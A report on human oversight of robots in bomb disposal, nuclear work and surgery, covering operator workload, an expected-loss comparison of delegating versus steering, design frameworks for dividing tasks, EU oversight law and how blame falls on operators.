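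Problems can also affect the whole group at once. During one windy shift, the radio network failed repeatedly for the first hour and a half, and each restart of the network meant restarting every vehicle. The waiting times above are for robots that fail independently. If 20 valve robots lose their network together and each needs 30 seconds to restart, the last one waits nine and a half minutes for the operator.

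### When the number of robots changes

Robots break down, run out of power or join partway through a job, so the number an operator supervises may change. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and people had to report its colour and rate their workload.

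Adding or removing two drones between clips had little effect on accuracy. Adding eight or more made people less accurate, while removing that many made them slightly more accurate. After a small decrease, people tended to report a higher workload than when the number had stayed the same, as if some of the earlier effort carried over. After a small increase, they tended to report the same workload or a lower one.

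This suggests adding robots a few at a time, and removing several at once when an operator needs relief. The evidence for this is weak because Hunt and colleagues report no significance tests and their participants only watched. The researchers also point out that software could do most of this monitoring, leaving the operator to assign tasks and deal with new problems.

In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), eighteen volunteers gave tasks to a group of robots through a language model. The volunteers' heart rate and skin conductance stayed fairly stable when the robots could carry out a task immediately, but rose when a plan failed and the person had to step in again. An operator may therefore manage ten robots easily when plans succeed but struggle with the same ten when several plans fail, so the limit on robots per operator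 has to allow for those failures.

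## How much should an operator delegate when a mistake is costly?

An operator should delegate a step when the robot would do less harm on average with the operator watching than with the operator steering. That depends on how often the robot fails, how often the operator catches a failure in time, and how often the operator makes mistakes at the controls. All three can change from one step to the next.

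### Comparing expected losses

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a way to decide whether a person or a machine should be the one to detect failures. It weighs how often each would miss a failure or raise a false alarm, how common failures are, and what right and wrong decisions cost. A simpler version of this reasoning can compare delegation with steering. Let r be the share of jobs the robot gets wrong, c the share of those errors the operator catches in time, and m the share of jobs the operator gets wrong when steering. If every error does the same harm, delegation is safer when

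r · (1 − c) < m

Suppose the robot makes a harmful error on 2% of valves, and an operator who steers makes one on 0.6%. Delegating then results in fewer harmful errors only if the operator catches more than 70% of the robot's errors (c > 0.7). In the flight simulation described earlier, people with other tasks caught only about a third of the failures of a system that performed steadily. An operator who did no better would let through errors on 1.3% of valves, more than twice the rate for steering.

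Now suppose engineers reduce the robot's failure rate to 0.5%. The operator sees so few failures that they stop looking closely and catch only 20% of them. The uncaught rate is 0.5% × 0.8 = 0.4%, so delegating is still safer than steering. Once a robot fails less often than a person who steers, as this one does, delegating is safer even if the operator catches nothing.

But with the old robot, an operator who caught 80% of errors would also have let through 0.4%. The plant would be no safer than with that operator, because the loss of attention would cancel the benefit of the engineers removing three quarters of the robot's failures.

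Operators also interrupt robots that are doing well. If they wrongly stop the robot on 10% of valves and steer it themselves, they make errors on 0.6% of those valves, which adds about 0.06 percentage points. The total of 0.46% is still below 0.6%, but the advantage of delegating shrinks by almost a third.

Finding out the rates is much harder than doing the arithmetic. To have an 80% chance of showing that 0.4% is really lower than 0.6%, a plant would need records of about 19,500 valves closed by delegating and another 19,500 closed by steering. At 20 valves a day, that is almost four years of work for each method. A bomb squad is unlikely ever to have that many records. The comparison is therefore most useful for finding out which assumption a decision depends on.

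### When errors differ in harm

Delegated errors may do more or less harm than steering errors. If 0.4% of delegated actions and 0.6% of steered ones end in an uncaught error, delegation loses its advantage once the average robot error does more than 1.5 times as much harm as the average steering error. This could easily happen, because an operator who feels or sees the gripper slip will usually stop pushing, while a robot that has misjudged the valve may continue until something breaks. But software can hold the force below a fixed limit more reliably than a tired person can.

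Time pressure can favour a worse robot. Suppose an error costs 1,000 units of harm, steering takes five minutes and tapping takes two. The robot fails on 2% of valves, and the operator catches a fifth of the failures, which leaves 1.6%. If each minute of delay costs h units, the expected losses are

steering: 6 + 5h  delegating: 16 + 2h

If a slow leak does one unit of damage a minute, steering is better, with total damage of 11 units against 18 for delegating. If a fast leak does five units a minute, delegating is better, with 26 units against 31 for steering, even though the robot makes nearly three times as many harmful errors. But hurrying also makes people worse at checking plans, as the consent experiment with airline pilots showed, so c may fall when the operator most wants to delegate.

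A single failure rate for the whole job combines mistakes that operators can undo with mistakes they can't. If the arm drifts off course in open space, the operator can usually back it out, but a cut to the wrong pipe can't be undone. Suppose the robot errs on 2% of approaches and 2% of cuts, and operators can undo 95% of the bad approaches before they do any harm. The rate of harmful errors is then 0.1% for the approach and 2% for the cut. Judged against a 0.6% steering error rate, the robot is good enough for the approach but not for the cut.

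Danger to the operator is a strong reason to use a robot but usually not a reason to delegate to it, because the operator is just as far away when steering the robot as when tapping a goal for it. Danger becomes a reason to delegate when steering can't do the job and the alternative is to send somebody in. Suppose a technician working by hand makes a mistake 0.2% of the time and a robot 1% of the time. A mistake destroys a building either way, but by hand it also kills the technician, which we count as ten times as bad as losing the building. The expected loss is then 0.2% × 11 = 2.2% of a building by hand, against 1% with the robot.

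Radiation harms people even when they make no mistakes. In Uncrewed Systems Technology's *In conversation* (2025), the roboticist Barry Lennox gives the UK limit for nuclear workers as 20 millisieverts a year and says electric systems can typically withstand about 50 sieverts, or 2,500 times as much. At 10 millisieverts an hour, a worker would reach the annual limit in two hours, while the electronics would last about 5,000 hours.

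### Bomb disposal

Bomb technicians call approaching a device in a protective suit "the long walk." Most bomb disposal robots have only one arm, according to InternetUA's *Новий робот дозволяє саперам знешкоджувати вибухівку дистанційно* (2026), so harder tasks still require a technician at the device.

Delay causes some of the trouble with steering. *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency* (2023) reports interviews with 13 expert operators from nuclear maintenance, underwater work, bomb disposal and surgery. One bomb disposal operator described opening a car door to reach a device. The gripper can slip as the door swings, and the operator has less than a second to react. A wireless link can delay the signal by one to two seconds, so the gripper may lose its hold before the operator sees it slipping. The team solved this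 by taping a crowbar to the robot and hooking the door open.

Holding on to a moving door is a good job to delegate, because the robot can sense a slip and tighten its grip without waiting for a signal from the operator. Deciding whether to open the door is better left to the operator, because the door may be wired to the device and a wrong decision can't be reversed.

Minerva Humanoids, a San Francisco startup, divides the work similarly for Roger, the humanoid robot it presented in October 2026. *Minerva Humanoids raises $10M for humanoids that do dangerous jobs* (Dina, 2026) reports that a specialist wearing a virtual-reality headset sees through the robot's cameras and does the fine manipulation. The company's software handles balance, navigation and getting up after a fall. The right-hand column below is a judgement based on the comparison above.

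| Step | Who does it with Roger | How far to delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to the area | Software | Fully, while the robot is well away from the device |
| The last few metres | Software | Only along a route the operator has approved, and slowly |
| Staying upright | Software | Fully, since nobody can balance a robot through a headset |
| Choosing what to touch | Specialist | Not at all |
| Gripping, lifting and cutting | Specialist | Only fast reflexes, such as tightening a slipping grip |

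Balance is the weak point. If Roger falls onto a device, the operator has no time to catch the error, so c is close to zero and the unsupervised failure rate has to be very low. A tracked robot with one arm is far less likely to fall over. Suppose a humanoid spared technicians 15 long walks in every 100 callouts but fell beside the device in one of them. Whether that is a good trade depends on how dangerous the walks are, how often such a fall sets off the device, and who is nearby when it goes off.

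In its press release, Minerva Humanoids (2026) promises specialists "full control" from a safe distance. That can't be literally true of a robot whose software keeps it upright, since the software may have to shift the body while the specialist is using the robot's hands. The company also says that operators learn to control the whole body in minutes, but learning to recognise when the robot is about to lose its balance takes much longer. The bomb disposal, nuclear and underwater operators in the interviews considered it essential to have a thorough engineering understanding of what their system can and can't do.

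Minerva planned its first paid trials for autumn 2026. It has shown its work at a NATO bomb disposal centre in Slovakia and tested the robot at an airport, but InternetUA and Dina give no failure rates from either place. Until the company publishes some, nobody outside it can estimate r.

### Nuclear work

In the interviews, people who maintain reactors clearly distinguished between approaching an object and touching it. They were comfortable with pre-programmed movements that bring the arm close, but "not when it comes to actually doing the task", as one operator said. He or she gave the example of screwing in a nut, where a person needs to feel whether the threads have crossed.

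They are willing to delegate the approach largely because of how the plant prepares it. One specialist writes each movement and a second reviews it before the plant releases it for use. Staff know the layout of the reactor and fasten down loose objects. People have removed most of what could go wrong, so the robot rarely fails on the approach and doesn't need to be clever.

Decommissioning an old plant is much less predictable. *From traditional robotic deployments towards assisted robotic deployments in nuclear decommissioning* (2025) describes sealed cells with incomplete or outdated records, and cites an estimate that uncertainty about the work required can reach 300% of the preliminary plan. A fallen pipe may now block a path that was safe on the drawings. Teams follow rules of thumb such as "do not get stuck", because a robot that nobody can retrieve becomes more radioactive waste.

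A division of work that takes account of these differences might look like this:

| Step | Reactor maintenance | Decommissioning an old cell |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the work area | Robot follows a reviewed movement | Robot plans from a fresh survey, slowly, with the operator watching |
| Choose the target | Operator | Operator, after checking it from a second camera |
| Touch, turn or cut | Operator, with force feedback | Operator, with a force limit set in software |
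| Wipe or scan a surface | Robot holds the force, operator picks the area | The same, after a trial on a harmless patch |
| Retreat after a fault | Robot retraces its path | Operator decides, in case something has moved |

An operator can delegate part of a contact task. In the swabbing experiment, the robot regulated how hard the tool pressed while the operator chose where it went. García Cárdenas and colleagues point out that without this regulation, small errors in speed can make the tool lift off the surface or press too hard. This is compatible with the maintenance workers' wish to feel the nut themselves, because the tasks differ. The right force for wiping a flat surface is known in advance, but an operator starting a nut uses the force to tell whether the threads have caught.

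Research on what nuclear workers want doesn't show much demand for more autonomy. For *Robot teleoperation design requirements from end users in nuclear facilities* (2025), Kenan, Bremner and Giuliani gathered the views of people who would use such robots. In *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues draw three requirements from that work. The whole team should have access to the information, the screen should show the job's status without distracting anyone, and operators should have more than one camera view. These are mostly ways to raise c, the chance that somebody notices a mistake.

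Kenan and colleagues built an interface to meet these requirements and tested it with eight pairs of people, mostly students, in a simulation of the Zwentendorf nuclear power plant in Austria. One person flew a drone with a radiation sensor and the other drove a robot with an arm. Pairs who sat together finished in an average of 293 seconds when they shared a display and 385 seconds when each person saw only their own robot's camera. Pairs who shared the display from separate places took 352 seconds and rated their workload at 58 out of 100, compared with 38 for those sitting together.

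A second person at the same screen may therefore help as much as a better robot, although eight pairs is a small sample. The study didn't test physical contact, because the simulation reduced turning a valve to a single click once the arm was within range.

Nuclear organisations are also slow to accept robots without a track record. After a five-day exercise with Germany's nuclear disaster response organisation, *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022) reported that reliability was the main priority and that responders were very cautious about equipment nobody had systematically evaluated. Even remote steering has seen limited direct use in nuclear power plants, mainly for safety reasons, according to *iFAN Ecosystem* (2026). This caution makes sense given the arithmetic above, because a robot that has done 50 jobs without a failure could still fail on about 6% of future jobs, ten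 times the steering error rate in the example.

Regulations also limit delegation. In the UK and many other countries, they often require the operator to be in complete control of a remote vehicle or tool during decommissioning, according to *From traditional robotic deployments towards assisted robotic deployments in nuclear decommissioning*. The paper therefore proposes adding help gradually. The robot might first keep the tool on a straight line or a flat plane, then avoid collisions, and later carry out set actions such as opening a hatch or scanning a glovebox floor. The operator would need a quick way back to manual control at every stage.

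### Surgery

Surgeons have their own scale of autonomy, from Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) in *Medical robotics*. The right-hand column applies it to a row of stitches.

| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | The surgeon steers every movement |
| 1 | Robot assistance | The surgeon steers, and the robot steadies or limits the movement |
| 2 | Task autonomy | The surgeon marks where the stitches go, and the robot sews them |
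| 3 | Conditional autonomy | The robot proposes a plan, the surgeon approves it, and the robot sews |
| 4 | High autonomy | The robot decides on the plan and sews while a surgeon supervises |
| 5 | Full autonomy | No surgeon takes part |

Tap-to-act corresponds to level 2, or to level 3 if the robot proposes the grasp or path for approval. Most surgical robots are below level 2. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) examined the 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between 2015 and 2023. They placed 86% at level 1 and 6% at level 3.

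Research robots have operated with more autonomy. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous robotic laparoscopic surgery for intestinal anastomosis*, had a robot sew together the cut ends of the intestine in living pigs. The robot planned the stitches and a person approved the plan. If the tissue moved too much, the robot proposed a new plan and asked for approval again. This confirmation step is well placed because the operator checks the plan when the conditions it was based on have changed, rather than before every stitch.

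In *SRT-H* (2025), Kim, Chen and colleagues tested a robot on the part of a gallbladder removal that involves clipping and cutting a duct and an artery. The robot learned from recordings of people doing the procedure. It completed all 17 steps on each of eight pig gallbladders without anyone taking over, and corrected some of its own mistakes. Eight successes out of eight is impressive for such a long procedure, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 31%. The organs came from dead pigs, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing.

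A surgeon using such a robot on a patient could decide what to clip and delegate placing the clips. One of the worst errors in this operation is cutting the duct that drains the liver after mistaking it for the one that drains the gallbladder. The surgeon could mark the duct, let the robot place the clips, and check the anatomy again before allowing the cut. A misplaced clip can do harm, but removing a clip is easier than repairing a severed duct.

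Bleeding limits how much attention a surgeon can save by delegating to a robot. The surgeons in *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements* said they have to respond to it within seconds. A robot arm at a valve can stop and wait for help, but a patient keeps bleeding when a surgical robot stops. So the surgeon has to follow the operation closely enough to take over at any moment, even while the robot is sewing well. Delegation can make the work easier or the stitches more even, but it doesn't free the surgeon to do anything else.

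These surgeons, unlike the other operators, also thought they could judge their robots without an engineer's understanding of the machine. They relied instead on the manufacturer's reputation and on specialists who could explain a fault. That is reasonable for a robot that copies the surgeon's hand movements. If the robot chooses its own movements, surgeons also need to know which kinds of tissue and anatomy it gets wrong, and they can't learn this from the manufacturer's reputation.

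### Three ways to divide the work

Researchers disagree about how to choose among divisions like those above. Parasuraman and colleagues, who split automation into four stages, would have designers pick a level for each stage and then check how it affects people, mainly their workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. Designers then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious its errors would be. For a bomb disposal robot, this approach might lead designers to automate much of the work of mapping the room but very little of the decision about what to cut.

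Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, reject levels of autonomy as a scientific basis for design. They argue that autonomy isn't a single quantity, since the same machine can be self-sufficient in one situation and helpless in another. Sheridan was surprised at how seriously people had taken his scale.

The criticism is strongest when two robots share a level. Suppose both wait for approval before they grip a valve, but one shows the path its elbow will take and lets the operator move the grasp by 2 cm, while the other offers only "yes" and "no". Both are at level 5 on the ten-level scale, yet an operator would catch far more mistakes with the first. A defender of levels can answer that somebody still has to decide whether the robot waits for approval at all, and that researchers need some way to rank designs to compare them. The meta-analysis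 of automation failures depended on such a ranking. The four-stage version also avoids giving a whole robot one number.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) propose an alternative in *Coactive Design*. For each step, the designer lists who could do it, who could help, and what they would need from each other. The operator and the robot must each be able to see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and influence it. For example, a robot may be able to turn a wheel but be bad at recognising rust, while the operator can see the rust but can't feel the wheel. The design then needs a clear picture of the stem, a display of the force, and a way for the operator to tell the robot to push less hard, a list that a chart of levels wouldn't produce.

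But the method doesn't determine how much to delegate. It can also produce a long list of ways for the person and robot to help each other, and each one takes time to build and may take up the operator's attention. Johnson worked on Team IHMC's entry, which came second in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, but that result doesn't show how much the method contributed. Supporters can reply that the list is meant to show designers their options before they build anything, and that designers needn't build every option.

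Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, treats automation and human control as two separate scales, so more of one doesn't have to mean less of the other. He recommends aiming for high levels of both. For example, a digital camera sets the focus and exposure by itself, while the photographer decides what to photograph and when.

Two parties may not be able to make the same decision at the same moment, but Shneiderman's approach can still work if the person and the robot control different things, such as the path and the force in the swabbing task. Experiments do find trade-offs. In *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025), one control mode made people more efficient and reduced their workload but harmed their situation awareness, while another improved awareness but made them less efficient. A trade-off between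 two particular modes doesn't rule out a third design that improves on both.

Claiming high human control is easier than providing it, though. An operator who has only half a second to press "stop" has little control over the outcome. Designers can test how much control operators have by introducing a fault and measuring how often operators change the result before any harm is done.

When mistakes are serious, Bradshaw and Johnson's side seems to have the better account of interface design, because c varies with what the operator can see, predict and change. A team still has to decide who does each step, and the four stages and the expected-loss comparison are more useful for that. The team could first list the forms of help, estimate how much each would raise c, and then work out whether the robot is safe enough to be given the step.

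### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system in a safe state. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

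These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses the Act lists, such as safety components in the supply of gas or electricity. The later date is for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, so it applies to most surgical robots.

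The EU's Machinery Regulation applies sooner, from 20 January 2027. Where relevant, it requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a "supervisory function" that lets a person receive information from the machine remotely. The function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's movements and working area, and alert them to dangers that require them to step in. The supervisor can use it only to start or stop the machine or to move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate when the function is inactive.

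The supervisory function is meant for somebody who watches a robot. An operator who taps a valve or moves a grasp by 2 cm does more than that function allows, so a tap-to-act robot would presumably also need controls that meet the regulation's other requirements. One person overseeing 20 robots on a single screen would also find it hard to keep the required complete view, unless the robots are very good at reporting their own problems.

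Two of the three jobs above fall partly outside these laws. The AI Act doesn't cover systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. The Machinery Regulation excludes machinery built specially for military or police use, and machinery for nuclear installations if compliance could undermine nuclear safety. An army's bomb disposal robot may therefore be subject to neither law, in which case its operators depend on the army's own rules.

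### Who gets the blame

A law that puts a person in charge of oversight also makes it easier to blame that person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, warns that responsibility can fall on a human operator who had little control over what an automated system did. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In this comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

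One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Many accounts attribute the accident to operator error, though the operators were acting on what the panel showed. A robot could mislead its operator in the same way if its screen showed "valve closed" once the arm had finished moving, without measuring whether the valve had closed.

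The Uber crash is a less clear case, because the operator could have braked but was watching a television show. Still, investigators blamed both her and Uber, and only she faced criminal charges.

The expected-loss comparison can also create a crumple zone. Suppose a plant knows that its robot fails on 2% of valves, and justifies using it by assuming that operators will catch 80% of the failures. If they catch only a third, somebody will eventually miss a bad grasp, and the operator will be on record as having approved it, even though the plant's assumption is largely at fault. Before relying on a figure like 80%, the plant should introduce faults in a simulator and measure how many its own operators catch, both at the start and at the end of a shift. It should also record what the screen showed before each accident and how many seconds the operator had to respond, so that an investigator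 can tell whether the operator could have prevented it.
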